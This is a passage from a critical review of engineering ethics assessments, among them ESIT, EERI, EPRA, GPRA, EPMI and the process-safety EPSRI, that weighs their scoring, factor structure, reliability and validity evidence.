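The ESIT's P score is the fraction of the 60 ranking points that go to postconventional questions, so it runs from 0 to about .97. N2 uses the same formula as in DIT-2, but because P is entered as a fraction, the ratings affect N2 much more than P does. *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)* (Freeborn, Sweeney and Major, 2026) reports scores for 20 engineering professors who teach ethics. The standard deviation was .13 for P and 1.23 for N2, so nearly all the variation in N2 came from the ratings.

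In the first trial, the developers gave the ESIT to students, mostly third- and fourth-year engineering undergraduates, at the start and end of a semester. Some were taking classes with ethics content, and a control group had no explicit ethics instruction. Mazzurco and colleagues quote the starting averages below. Freeborn and colleagues give the later averages, which cover 425 students with ethics teaching and 25 without and appear to be from the end of the semester.

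| Score | Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Ethics teaching | .505 | .523 |
| P | No ethics teaching | .479 | .489 |
| N2 | Ethics teaching | 2.97 | 3.33 |
| N2 | No ethics teaching | 2.59 | 2.63 |

The final gap of .69 in N2 overstates the effect of the teaching, because the two groups already differed by .38 at the start. The remaining .31 is a better estimate, though a control group of 25 makes it imprecise. The developers found significant improvement in several, but not all, of the stand-alone ethics classes, and only with the score that takes more than one schema into account. Students who had received ethics instruction before the semester did not start with significantly higher scores than the others, which the developers thought might mean that the gains do not last.

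They also found, without having set out to test it, that the paper version of the ESIT had a higher response rate than the online version and was more sensitive to teaching. The test is long, with six dilemmas and 12 questions for each, and students may skim more on a screen. But since the response rates differed, the two versions may also have reached different kinds of students. Outside ethics testing, *Assessing College Critical Thinking* also reports an advantage for paper over online testing among electrical engineering and computer science students at 35 Chinese institutions. Several later ESIT studies collected their answers online, so a difference between their scores and those of a paper study may come partly from the medium.

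N2 scores are also hard to compare across studies. Most of the student averages that Freeborn and colleagues list fall between 1.8 and 3.5, but one study reports averages below .6 for students with ordinary P scores. Its researchers probably calculated N2 differently.

Language also affects the scores. In the main course that Mazzurco and colleagues studied, 96 native English speakers averaged 3.32 on N2 and 50 other students averaged 2.67. Eighteen-year-olds also scored higher than slightly older classmates, but the difference was not significant among native speakers alone.

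Poor English may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploring the relations between ethical reasoning and moral intuitions*, Clancy and Zhu cite earlier work by Clancy that attributes foreign students' lower scores to culture. They gave the ESIT to 99 engineering students in Shanghai with very good English before and after a course on global engineering ethics, and scores rose significantly. This suggests that the test can detect change outside the countries where researchers had mostly used it, but there was no comparison group, so the rise could also reflect practice with the test.

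### The Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument

One EERI dilemma concerns a soap box derby, a race for small cars without engines. A student team has built a car for children with disabilities. An adult in the back seat has full control, and the child has a steering wheel that does nothing, with a spring to make it feel real. Before the first test run, the parent of a 14-year-old with a cognitive disability tells the child to drive carefully, then asks a team member to say that the wheel works. The lie would take advantage of the disability, and the child might feel responsible for losing the race or for an accident.

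Respondents say whether they would lie, choosing yes, no or "can't decide", then rate 12 considerations and rank four of them. Some of the 12 concern the respondent's own comfort, such as whether the parent would think less of them. Others concern rules against lying, the profession's code of ethics, or whether the benefit outweighs the harm. As in DIT-2, the decision does not affect the scores.

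In *The Development of an Instrument for Assessing Individual Ethical Decision-making*, Zhu, Zoltowski and colleagues describe three versions of the test. The first had eight dilemmas and went to 312 people. For the second, which 175 people took, the team wrote extra items so they could discard the weaker ones. The third version kept six dilemmas, and more than 800 people had taken it by 2014.

Some of the revisions show how much an item's wording matters. The team wrote one item, about being "held responsible" for a bad outcome, to appeal to self-interest. Respondents chose it about as often as they chose postconventional items, so the team changed "held responsible" to "blamed." Another item concerned whether some buildings violated the city's code. That was a question of fact rather than value, so the team changed it to whether the city should apply its code consistently.

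Alpha for the ratings ranged from .72 to .85 in five of the six dilemmas and was .565 in the other. The five higher figures meet the usual standard for comparing groups, but they are not direct evidence for three schemas. If an alpha covers all the ratings in a dilemma, respondents who rate everything as important will raise it, as with the DIT-2 total score that Choi and colleagues analyzed.

Zhu and colleagues also interviewed 51 students at four universities, observed their team meetings, and found all three kinds of reasoning in what the students said. This is some evidence that the schemas describe how engineering students talk about their projects, though the researchers were looking for those schemas from the start.

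### Three factors in each story, but not across stories

The most thorough check of the EERI's structure is *Statistical Analysis and Report on Scale Validation Results* (Odom and Zoltowski, 2019). It covers 1,178 responses from students in a Purdue program where teams design things for community organizations. Most of the students were in their first year. The EERI has 72 items, 12 for each dilemma, and the theory predicts that the item ratings will form three groups, one for each schema.

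Odom and Zoltowski used partial confirmatory factor analysis, which lies between exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis. They extracted three factors from the ratings, checked which items loaded on which factor, and calculated the fit indices that researchers normally report for a confirmatory model. When an item loaded on the wrong factor, or loaded below .3 on the right one, they usually removed it and ran the analysis again. They did this for each dilemma separately and then for all the items together.

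| Dilemma | Items removed | CFI before | CFI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | .954 | .975 |
| 2 | 2 | .935 | .968 |
| 3 | 3 | .938 | .988 |
| 4 | 3 | .874 | .979 |
| 5 | 3 | .933 | .988 |
| 6 | 3 | .954 | .980 |
| All together | 16 | .685 | .717 |

Before the removals, only two dilemmas passed the usual CFI threshold of .95. Afterwards all six did, and each passed on at least three of the four indices the researchers calculated. The pooled items failed badly both times. Their good RMSEA values, .050 before and .054 after, are weak evidence of fit because RMSEA divides the misfit by the model's degrees of freedom, and a model with 72 items has more than 2,000.

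The success within single dilemmas is less impressive than it looks, because three factors that can each load on any item will usually reproduce the correlations among nine or ten items fairly well. The researchers also used the same data to choose which items to drop and to measure the improvement, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. In the sixth dilemma, one personal interest item loaded strongly with the postconventional ones. The researchers kept it and suggested changing its label.

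Within a story, respondents who give weight to one appeal to rules tend to give weight to the others. The pooled result suggests that this consistency does not carry over well to other stories. Someone who thinks rules against lying matter a great deal in the derby story may care little about building codes in a housing dilemma. This is a problem for the total score, because adding up six stories makes sense only if people have a general tendency toward postconventional reasoning that appears in all of them.

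Odom and Zoltowski suggest two explanations. The three factors may measure different things in different stories. For example, the apparent postconventional factor in the derby story may really be concern for a vulnerable child. Alternatively, the schemas may be the same in every story, but the change of context disrupts the pattern in the ratings. Their pooled model cannot separate these explanations because it has no factors for the stories. Ratings of items about the same parent and child will be correlated simply because the items share a story, and three schema factors cannot account for those correlations. A model with factors for both schemas and stories would show how much of a person's score is due to each.

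A small general tendency could still be useful, since adding dilemmas averages out what is particular to each one, but it might take many dilemmas. If people's P scores on any two dilemmas correlated at .15, a total over six dilemmas would have a reliability of only .51, and reaching .70 would take 14. If the correlations were .30, six dilemmas would be enough to reach .70.

Schemas seem to fit the DIT-2 better than the EERI. When Choi and colleagues fitted a three-schema model to ratings from all five DIT-2 stories, it scored .85 on one fit index, still below the usual minimum. The difference suggests that the EERI's items are part of the problem, not just the idea of schemas, though its size is uncertain because the two studies used different methods.

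Odom and Zoltowski analyzed only the ratings, because rankings are unsuitable for ordinary factor analysis. P depends only on the rankings, so defenders of these tests can reply that the analysis leaves out the most important task. The rankings may reveal a stable preference that doesn't show in the ratings. Odom and Zoltowski think their results probably apply to the rankings too, since respondents rank the same items that they rate.

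This reply is somewhat persuasive for P but not very persuasive for N2, which uses the ratings directly. Even for P, it justifies running a different check, not assuming that the score is sound. Researchers can calculate a P score for each dilemma and see how well the six scores agree. The EERI alphas that Zhu and colleagues published do not measure this agreement, since they are for ratings.

Removing the 16 items would also cause a problem for scoring. Nine of them were maintaining norms items, five were postconventional and two were personal interest. Odom and Zoltowski warn that N2 may depend on having similar numbers of postconventional and personal interest items, and that the shortened test would need either new evidence for its scores or a new scoring formula. Writing replacement items would restore the balance but require another large sample.

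### First-year students on DIT-2, the EERI and a concept map

If the EERI and DIT-2 both measure moral reasoning, their scores should agree with each other and perhaps with what students know about ethics. Cimino, Streiner and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing First-Year Engineering Student Conceptions of Ethical Decision-Making*, gave DIT-2 to 440 first-year engineering students and a revised EERI to 425 others, at three universities in the northeastern United States. Some students also drew a concept map of ethical decision-making, which is a diagram of ideas and the links between them.

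The researchers scored the maps in two ways. First, they used a formula that gives five points for each level in the deepest branch, ten for each crosslink between branches, and one for each remaining concept. A map with five concepts, two levels and three crosslinks earns 42 points, 30 of them from the crosslinks. Second, raters used a rubric to judge how complete, well organized and correct each map was.

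On both tests, P and N2 scores correlated weakly, if at all, with total map scores (-.18 to .10). Cimino and colleagues conclude that knowing about ethical concepts and reasoning about a dilemma may draw on different abilities. That is plausible, but the study was too small to establish it. Only 54 students had both a DIT-2 score and a map, and 65 had both an EERI score and a map, so the researchers could easily have missed a true correlation of .25. The figure of 54 is also puzzling, because only one university used both DIT-2 and the maps, and it supplied just 34 maps. Instructors differed in how much they stressed the map exercise, and the study took place during the pandemic, when students were less engaged than usual.

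Nobody can tell from this study how well the two tests agree with each other, because each student took only one. What it does show is that their scores are on different scales:

| Test | Average P | Average N2 |
|---|---|---|
| DIT-2 | 36.6 | 35.3 |
| EERI | 57.5 | 54.7 |

An average of 54.7 on DIT-2 would put these first-years slightly above the dental students, seminarians and philosophers in the 1999 study. They may reason in a more principled way about engineering, where they feel more responsible for the outcome, or the EERI's postconventional items may be easier to recognize as the right choices. Cimino and colleagues point out that the EERI has no norms for different levels of education, so a score of 55 on it has no settled meaning, and it would be a mistake to compare it with the DIT-2 norms.

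On the DIT-2 itself, the engineering students scored slightly higher than first-year students in general, by about 2.5 points on P and 1.9 on N2. Both differences are less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the comparison norms date from 2005 to 2009.

### Education, experience and professional rules

DIT-2 scores seem to rise as engineering students progress through college. LaPatin, Roy and colleagues gave a three-story version of the test to 500 engineering students at two public universities in fall 2020 (*Measuring ethical development of engineering students across universities and class years*, 2022).

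| Year | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.3 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| Second | 30.6 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| Third | 28.6 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
| Fourth | 25.6 | 25.5 | 38.7 |

The difference in N2 between first-year and final-year students is about a third of a standard deviation, well below the .80 standard deviations that Rest's group found in earlier studies of college students. LaPatin and colleagues compared different students in each year, so some of the difference may come from which students stayed in engineering. They also used a lenient significance level of 10%, although the difference in N2 would also be significant at the usual 5%.

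The gap between the universities was larger, with an average N2 score of 40.0 at the southern one and 33.6 at the midwestern one. LaPatin and colleagues suggest that the curriculum may be responsible, since the southern university's civil engineering program had more courses that met the accreditation requirements on ethics. But only about a tenth of the respondents were civil engineers, and the two universities may also admit different kinds of students. Political leaning was more strongly associated with the three scores than university or year was, which supports the earlier warning about comparing groups with different politics.

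The engineering tests show less sign of growth. Wagner, Burkey and colleagues (2024), in *The Challenges of Assessing In-the-Moment Ethical Decision-Making*, used the EERI to measure change in 178 students over a four-year engineering degree. N2 did not change significantly, and P fell by 3.4 points. Freeborn and colleagues cite a study in which 81 final-year students who took the ESIT scored slightly lower than 63 first-year students on P and slightly higher on N2.

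In a study by Freeborn and colleagues, 38 engineering faculty at the University of Alabama had a lower average P score on the ESIT than any of the student groups they were compared with. The researchers had invited 154 faculty to take the test online for $30. Of the 52 who did, 14 were excluded because they left too much blank or ranked nonsensical questions too highly. Among the remaining 38, the 20 who taught ethics averaged .42 and the other 18 averaged .40, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was small and came from one university, and the researchers did not test the difference between faculty and students.

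Freeborn and colleagues think that the professors received little ethics training and that it concentrated on rules. In a dilemma about industrial lubricants leaking into groundwater, 24 of the 38 professors ranked a maintaining norms question first, and only 8 ranked a postconventional question first. They described their own teaching mostly in terms of contracts, laws, standards and professional integrity. Similarly, Cimino and colleagues suggest that small drops in first-year students' scores after an ethics course may occur because the students are learning to apply professional codes.

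The tests may therefore count some professional learning as a step backward, because they rank relying on rules below relying on ideals. Many engineering rules exist because earlier designs hurt people, and an experienced engineer may put a standard first for that reason. Zhu and colleagues question whether preferring universal values to conventional concerns is always a developmental achievement, because engineers need both to use established safety procedures and to criticize them. Neither test can detect that combination well, since a ranking point given to a safety standard cannot also go to a postconventional question. An engineer who puts a legal duty to report the leak first, because people drink the water, gets a lower P score than one who puts the general welfare first, even if both would report it.

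## The Engineering Professional Responsibility Assessment

The Engineering Professional Responsibility Assessment (EPRA) is a questionnaire about engineering students' sense of duty to act on ethical principles. A student can rank the principled questions first in every dilemma and still not feel this duty. Nathan Canney, a civil engineer at Seattle University, and Angela Bielefeldt, an engineering professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, developed the EPRA and published their main evidence for it in 2016.

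Students taking the EPRA respond to 50 short items on a seven-point scale, mostly by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and finish in 15 to 20 minutes. They don't read stories or rank anything. Unlike a reasoning test, which forces a choice between considerations, the EPRA lets a student strongly agree that engineers should serve the community, listen to the public and accept lower pay, without giving anything up.

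Researchers reverse the answers to negatively worded items, then average the items in each dimension to get its score. Seven of the eight dimensions have at least one such negative item, which reduces but does not eliminate the advantage of agreeing with every statement. In a later version from Georgia Tech, one dimension has three statements in favor of helping others and one against. Someone who strongly agrees with all four scores (7 + 7 + 7 + 1) / 4 = 5.5, slightly above the average for first-year engineering students on the same dimension of the EPRA.

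### A felt duty to help others

Canney and Bielefeldt define social responsibility as a desire or obligation to use one's professional abilities to help people in need, especially those in underserved and marginalized groups. Their catalogue entry for the instrument, *Engineering Professional Responsibility Assessment Tool (EPRA)*, traces the theory to the ethic of care, the tradition associated with Carol Gilligan's criticism of Kohlberg. The EPRA is mainly about concern for others, whereas the Defining Issues Test gives no credit for appeals to personal affection.

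The theory has three realms. In the first, personal social awareness, a person notices others in need, recognizes their own ability to help, and comes to feel that they should. In the second, professional development, a student learns to value skills such as communication and ethics, sees that engineers can use their skills to help, and starts to treat the community's views as part of a design problem. Both lead to the third, professional connectedness, a sense of obligation to help others through engineering. Canney and Bielefeldt first described this realm as a straight line of stages and later as a cycle, in which a person weighs the costs and benefits of service, acts, and may then feel more obliged than before.

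The table paraphrases one item from each dimension. The averages come from *Social Responsibility Attitudes of First Year Engineering Students* (Bielefeldt and Canney, 2014), a survey of 164 students at four institutions as they started college.

| Realm | Dimension | Items | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal social awareness | Awareness | 5 | Community groups need help | 5.9 |
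| | Ability | 4 | I can help to solve local problems | 5.6 |
| | Connectedness | 4 | I should help people who are worse off | 5.3 |
| Professional development | Base skills | 5 | How important is ethics to an engineer? | 6.2 |
| | Professional ability | 4 | Engineers have done a lot to fix the world's problems | 6.4 |
| | Analyze | 5 | Engineering decisions should allow for society's constraints | 5.5 |
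| Professional connectedness | Professional connectedness | 19 | I should use my engineering abilities to serve the community | 5.1 |
| | Costs and benefits | 4 | I would take a lower-paid career that served society | 5.3 |

This kind of responsibility goes well beyond avoiding harm. Under a rubric the developers later wrote for scoring interviews, students who spoke only of minimum duties, such as following ethics rules and protecting public safety, received the equivalent of a neutral answer on professional connectedness. To score higher, they had to be open to doing more, such as unpaid work for people in need. An engineer who is scrupulous about safety but sees charity as a private matter could therefore score in the middle of the scale.

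Women averaged 5.9 over all 50 items and men 5.3, a gap of almost one standard deviation. Women may feel more responsible, or they may be more willing to choose high ratings, and only a test of measurement invariance could begin to distinguish these explanations. That year, 19% of the invited students completed both surveys, and they may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't respond.

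### Expert review, factor structure and item difficulty

The developers took most of the items from existing surveys and revised the set several times. Experts commented on drafts, and students explained in cognitive interviews how they understood particular items. More than 1,000 students then took the final version.

The developers first analyzed these answers with structural equation modeling, a family of methods that includes confirmatory factor analysis and can also model how factors influence each other. They then used item response theory. *Exploring Interviews as Validity Evidence for the Engineering Professional Responsibility Assessment* (Canney, Bielefeldt and Rulifson, 2016) describes both sets of results as strong evidence for the instrument's internal structure.

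Item response theory adds an estimate of how difficult each item is, on the same scale as the respondents. For an attitude item, difficulty means how strong the attitude must be before a person is likely to agree. Canney and Bielefeldt used a Rasch model, which in its simplest form has two answers, agree and disagree:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the strength of the student's attitude and b is the item's difficulty. A student with a θ of 1 has an 88% chance of agreeing with an item of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. For items with seven answer options, the model applies the same formula to each step from one option to the next. The multidimensional version estimates a separate θ for each dimension.

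Difficulty matters because an item that nearly everyone endorses barely distinguishes between people. In the two-answer model, an item supplies P(1 − P) of information about a person. For the student above, that is .10 for the easiest item and .25 for the middle one, so the easiest item supplies less than half as much information. A questionnaire made only of easy items could identify the few students who reject social responsibility altogether, but could not separate the mildly committed from the strongly committed.

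According to Kim and Bairaktarova, the model fitted well and the items varied in difficulty, as they should. The first-year averages give a rough idea of which dimensions are easy to agree with, though they also depend on who answered. Students readily agreed that engineers do good in the world and that professional skills matter. They agreed less readily with items about what they themselves owed to others or would give up.

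The average scores also fit the theory fairly well. They fall from awareness to ability to connectedness in the personal realm, and they are lowest for professional connectedness, the end point of development in the theory. But the same order would appear if the items for early stages were simply easier to agree with. Nearly anyone can agree that some people have unmet needs, while accepting a cut in pay is harder. Showing that students pass through the stages in order would require following the same students over several years.

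The developers measured reliability with ordinal alpha, a version of Cronbach's alpha for answers in ordered categories. It is calculated from estimated correlations between the continuous opinions assumed to lie behind the answers of 1 to 7. Kim and Bairaktarova describe the results as acceptable to good across the dimensions. Comparisons with the usual .70 standard need caution, because ordinal alpha is usually higher than Cronbach's alpha for the same answers, especially when they cluster at one end of the scale. It also describes the reliability of the underlying opinions more than that of the averages researchers report.

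The developers also found that EPRA scores correlated with how much students had volunteered and with how much they wanted a career that helps people. Part of the first correlation arises because several EPRA items are about volunteering. These measures are also all self-reported, so a student who wants to look generous can raise every one.

The eight dimensions have not appeared in every population studied. Korkmaz, Toraman and Demir (2025), in *Adaptation of the Engineering Professional Responsibility Assessment Tool (EPRA) to Turkish Engineering Students*, collected answers from groups of 490 and 747 students. After an exploratory factor analysis, they kept 25 items in three factors. They report an alpha of .97, which implies an average correlation of about .56 between items. Three unrelated factors could not produce a figure that high, so either the factors overlap heavily or many students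 gave similar answers to every item. Translation may explain some of the difference from the American results. Even so, a researcher who wants to report eight separate scores for a new population would first need to check that the eight dimensions appear in that population's answers.

### Survey scores and interviews with the same students

Canney and colleagues compared the survey with interviews. In spring 2012 they asked professors at a large public university to recommend students with a wide range of views. Twenty-five students took the survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 45 minutes, too soon afterward for their attitudes to have changed.

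The researchers changed the interview format as they went, looking for one in which students would open up. Eleven students answered general questions about their careers and engineering's place in society, eight talked through their survey answers, and six drew timelines of events that had influenced them. The researchers dropped one interview because the student had read out her survey scores.

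Two of the researchers then rated each of the remaining 24 students from 1 to 5 on each dimension, using a rubric that seven experts had reviewed. For ability, a 1 meant the student felt unable to help others in any meaningful way, and a 5 described a "Superman" who could help on any front. Because survey answers had tended to be positive, the researchers matched an interview rating of 2 to the survey's neutral 4, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 to survey scores of 5, 6 and 7.

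The researchers applied two tests to each dimension. Spearman's rank correlation checks whether students who score high on the survey also rate high in the interview. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether either method gives systematically higher scores. The table orders the dimensions by how much their survey scores varied, and an asterisk marks a significant correlation.

| Dimension | Students rated | Standard deviation on survey | Squared rank correlation | Significant difference in level |
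|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 19 | .88 | .43* | Yes |
| Connectedness | 24 | .82 | .10 | No |
| Professional connectedness | 24 | .76 | .23* | No |
| Costs and benefits | 16 | .74 | .54* | Yes |
| Professional ability | 24 | .62 | .07 | Yes |
| Analyze | 19 | .57 | .01 | Yes |
| Awareness | 22 | .55 | .05 | Yes |
| Base skills | 13 | .50 | .04 | No |

Only professional connectedness passed both tests, but its correlation (p = .017) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing eight dimensions. The correlations for ability and for costs and benefits would still be significant after that correction.

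The Wilcoxon test is weak evidence of agreement here. Canney and colleagues count a nonsignificant result as agreement, but a small sample can produce one even when the methods differ, and only 13 students had a rating for base skills. The result also depends on the conversion table. If the researchers had equated a 3 in the interview with a 6 on the survey, the differences in level would have changed but not the rank correlations. The correlations are therefore better evidence, and five of the eight were close to zero.

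The interviews were much of the problem. They were not designed to cover the eight dimensions, and 11 of the 24 contained no usable evidence about base skills. The two raters gave identical ratings in only 42% of cases, and in another 20% one rater saw evidence of a dimension where the other saw none. They settled these disagreements by discussion, which produces a single rating but doesn't make it more accurate. The rubric also favors students who speak well. To get the top rating on awareness, for example, a student had to discuss how social problems are connected. Rest's group made the same criticism of Kohlberg's interviews.

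One problem with the survey itself is that scores were bunched near the top on several dimensions. Awareness and base skills both averaged above 6.2, and two methods are unlikely to rank people in the same order when they all give nearly the same answers. Canney and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the poor results. The table supports them, since the four dimensions with the least variation all had negligible correlations, while three of the four with the most variation had significant ones. The professors had mostly recommended active, outgoing students, which made the bunching worse. A broader sample might help, though the first-year students also averaged above 6 on two dimensions.

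Neither explanation works well for connectedness, the feeling that one ought to help others, because scores varied a good deal and all 24 students had a rating. Yet the survey and interview results barely agreed. *How engineering students define 'Social Responsibility'* (Canney, Russu and Bielefeldt, 2015) offers a possible reason. Students asked for a definition mostly wrote in the third person, about what people in general should do. Under the interview rubric, that way of speaking counts as neutral, while on the survey students only have to agree with a first-person statement. The interview may have missed a real conviction because of a habit of speech, or the survey may have recorded agreement with a sentence the student would never have come up with. The second possibility would be more serious for anyone who hopes to predict what people do at work.

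On all five dimensions with a significant difference in level, the survey score was higher more often than not. For costs and benefits, it was higher for 11 of 16 students and lower for one. Either survey answers that flatter the student or a strict scoring rubric would produce this pattern.

Canney and colleagues conclude that some of the interview cases still provide "strong evidence of validity," based on five students whose two profiles matched across the dimensions. But validity evidence has to come from the whole sample, including the 19 students whose profiles did not meet both tests. A fairer conclusion is that the comparison neither supports nor discredits the EPRA. A useful repeat of the study would have questions written for each dimension, a wider mix of students, and interviewers who had not seen the survey answers. The researchers recommend the first two.

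### A version for all majors

Jason Borenstein, who led the development of the Engineering and Science Issues Test, and others at Georgia Tech adapted the EPRA for students of any subject. *Generalized Professional Responsibility Assessment (GPRA)* (Borenstein, Zegura and colleagues, 2021) includes the questions and a key to the dimensions. The GPRA has 45 rated items. It replaces "engineers" with "people in my intended profession" and keeps only one question from the base skills dimension, about professional ethics.

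In a different kind of question on the survey, students distribute ten stones among eight qualities of a future job, including salary and helping people. Because the number of stones is limited, students cannot rate every quality highly.

The Online Ethics Center's catalogue entry for the 2018 version, *Generalized Professional Responsibility Assessment (GPRA)*, states that the instrument "has not undergone formal validation" and points to the evidence for the EPRA instead, although the developers changed the wording, length and population. The Georgia Tech team has since run some basic checks. In *The impact of community engagement on undergraduate social responsibility attitudes* (2023), Schiff, Lee and colleagues dropped three items that lowered reliability, then calculated Cronbach's alpha for each dimension with more than one item.

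| Dimension | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 5 | .65 |
| Ability | 4 | .75 |
| Connectedness | 4 | .80 |
| Analyze | 2 | .62 |
| Professional ability | 3 | .47 |
| Professional connectedness | 19 | .92 |
| Costs and benefits | 4 | .78 |

The alpha of .92 is high in large part because the scale has many items. Four items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about .71. The lowest alpha, .47, is too low even for comparing groups, and Schiff and colleagues advise caution about the whole professional development realm. Students averaged 6.3 out of 7 in that realm, so their scores varied little.

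High averages also make it hard to measure growth. In *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development* (2025), the same team reports on 124 students who took the GPRA just before college in 2017 and again in 2021. Professional development stayed at 6.4 and personal social awareness at 6.1. Because these scores were already near the top of the scale, the lack of change is weak evidence that college had no effect. Professional connectedness, which had room to move in either direction, fell from 5.65 to 5.43, about 0.3 standard deviations. On the job question, students came to put more weight on salary relative to helping people. The team had invited 2,995 students in 2017, so the 124 may not be typical.

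A shorter study with the EPRA had similar results. Bielefeldt and Canney followed students at five institutions from 2012 to 2014. Scores did not change significantly for 57% of the students, declined for 23% and improved for 20%. Those whose scores declined had started with higher scores than the rest. Random error would produce part of this pattern, because some students score unusually high by chance the first time and then drop back toward their usual level.

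The GPRA's wider reach allows comparisons between fields. The 2025 paper cites earlier research that found lower social responsibility among computer science undergraduates than among students overall. However, the items may not work the same way for both groups, since a programmer and a nurse may think of different activities when they read "community service".

### Moral identity among practicing engineers

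The Engineering Professional Moral Identity instrument (EPMI), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, has eight items about whether ethical responsibility is part of how engineers see themselves. The researchers adapted a widely used moral identity scale and surveyed 515 practicing engineers. Exploratory and confirmatory factor analyses supported two factors, internalization (how central being ethical is to a person's sense of self) and symbolization (how much they show it to others).

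Kim and colleagues present the EPMI as a complement to reasoning tests. In Rest's account of moral action, a person must care more about doing right than about competing goals, and someone who thinks of ethics as part of being an engineer may be more likely to have that priority. Moral identity also differs from what the EPRA measures. A structural engineer who would never sign off on an unsafe beam but has no interest in community service could score high on the EPMI and in the middle on the EPRA.

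The EPMI's main advantage is its sample of practicing engineers, since nearly all the evidence for the other instruments comes from students. Students who rate the importance of ethics to "a professional engineer" have to imagine the job, while practicing engineers have dealt with deadlines and managers, and some have had to decide whether to object to something. The factor results show that these engineers distinguish between holding an ethical identity and displaying it (symbolization), but not that high scorers behave differently at work. Symbolization may be especially hard to interpret in a workplace survey, because people who care about appearing ethical to colleagues may also care about how their answers look.

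## A process-safety test compared with a simulation

A team of chemical engineering educators has compared students' answers on an ethics test with their answers in a computer game set in a chemical plant. Both deal with process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous chemicals. The game adds deadlines, production targets and demanding colleagues, so the comparison is a rare check on whether students give the same answers under simulated pressure as they do on a questionnaire.

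### The Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument

The Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument (EPSRI) uses the format of DIT-2 and the EERI, with about ten considerations for each dilemma. The considerations represent the three levels into which Kohlberg grouped his six stages. Preconventional considerations concern the respondent's own interests, conventional ones concern coworkers, family and the employer, and postconventional ones concern the wider community and the environment.

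The published text, *Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument (EPSRI)*, contains five dilemmas:

- A design engineer chooses hoses for a lethal chemical. The cheap ones need replacing every month, which adds some risk of exposure, but they would help the engineer earn a $5,000 bonus.
- A hurricane may flood a plant in the suburbs of a city and knock out the generators that control the temperature of tanks of volatile chemicals. The engineer can ask for volunteers to stay through the storm, or do nothing and hope.
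- A new employee notices a steam leak that a coworker advises them to ignore.
- An operator can dismantle part of a stuck valve or speak to a supervisor first.
- A researcher decides whether to look for a substitute for an additive that may be harmful but that regulators have not restricted.

Each dilemma also has at least one irrelevant consideration to catch careless respondents, such as whether a pizza could reach the plant during the hurricane. These items are easier to spot than the impressive-sounding nonsense in DIT-2, so they are less likely to catch someone who picks items for how they sound.

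Butler, Anastasio and colleagues write in *Work in Progress* that they based the dilemmas on case studies and investigations of real accidents, many of them from the Chemical Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The stuck-valve dilemma, for example, closely resembles a 2016 fire at ExxonMobil's Baton Rouge refinery. Stransky, Bassett and colleagues write in *Exploring Student Decision Making Trends in Process Safety Dilemmas* that maintenance workers there were used to taking apart a faulty gearbox to open a valve by hand, against protocol.

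The first draft had eight dilemmas and 107 considerations. Seven experts reviewed half of it and five reviewed the other half, rating how realistic each dilemma was and how well each consideration fitted its level. The team then dropped one dilemma and 11 considerations. Reviewers also said the hose dilemma was hardly a dilemma, since they would simply buy the cheaper hose, so the team made that hose riskier. Only one reviewer of each half worked in the chemical industry. The others were engineering professors and education researchers, so the review reflects educators' views of what is realistic more than plant engineers' views.

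The statistical evidence was weak at first. *The creation, validation, and implementation of the Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument* (Butler, 2018) reports that a large trial did not fully validate the test, which led to removing another dilemma and six considerations and revising 22 more. When final-year students talked through the dilemmas aloud, they mainly used postconventional reasoning, but their EPSRI scores did not place all of them at that level. Stransky later developed the test further with exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis in *Exploring Senior Chemical Engineering Students' Approach to Process Safety Decision Making* (2023). CACHE, an educational nonprofit for chemical engineers, now describes the test as valid and reliable for final-year chemical engineering students.

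Even with a good factor structure, EPSRI ratings may show whose safety a student is thinking about more than how the student reasons. In the hurricane dilemma, the postconventional considerations are about the largest physical hazard, an explosion or toxic release near people's homes. Someone who cares only about following company rules could rate that hazard as very important, because the rules exist to prevent it. The EPSRI also treats concern for family and friends as conventional, while Rest's scheme would count it as personal interest.

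### The hurricane in a survey and in a game

In *Authentic process safety decisions in an engineering ethics context*, Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues (2020) gave the EPSRI to final-year chemical engineering students at three universities at the start of the fall 2019 term. The students then played the game *Contents Under Pressure* as homework over three weeks. The researchers could match both sets of answers for 148 students.

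The game builds on the hurricane dilemma and on the flooding of the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The player is a senior plant engineer who deals with a plant manager, a safety supervisor, three subordinates and an adopted daughter. The story covers fifteen days, and students could play only one story day per calendar day.

*Impact of Immersive Training on Senior Chemical Engineering Students' Prioritization* (Stransky, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which characters bring the player problems, each with two possible responses. Four meters track time, safety, reputation and productivity. For example, when heavy rain is forecast, the player can prepare for flooding, which may help the safety meter, or keep working toward the production quota. Before choosing, the player can see which meters a response will affect, but not whether it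 will raise or lower them. If a meter falls too low, the game records a failure and resets that meter to halfway.

The game also occasionally shows players a consideration, and they rate how relevant it was to their decision. The researchers compared these ratings with those from the EPSRI's hurricane dilemma. Both scales run from 1 to 5, and the table gives standard deviations in parentheses.

| Level | Survey prompts | Survey average | Game prompts | Game average |
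|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 4 | 3.66 (.71) | 13 | 3.88 (.40) |
| Conventional | 4 | 3.91 (.58) | 35 | 4.13 (.34) |
| Postconventional | 4 | 4.64 (.48) | 14 | 4.28 (.36) |

All three differences between the survey and the game were statistically significant. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from .98 in the survey to .40 in the game. (The paper's text gives the second figure as .62, which does not match its tables.) The gap between preconventional and conventional ratings was .25 in both settings, so the whole decrease came from postconventional ratings, whose lead over conventional ones fell from .73 to .15.

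The paper concludes that students in the game reasoned at a more conventional level, as theory predicts for their age. But they still rated postconventional considerations highest, so the results support the narrower claim that these considerations stood out less in the game.

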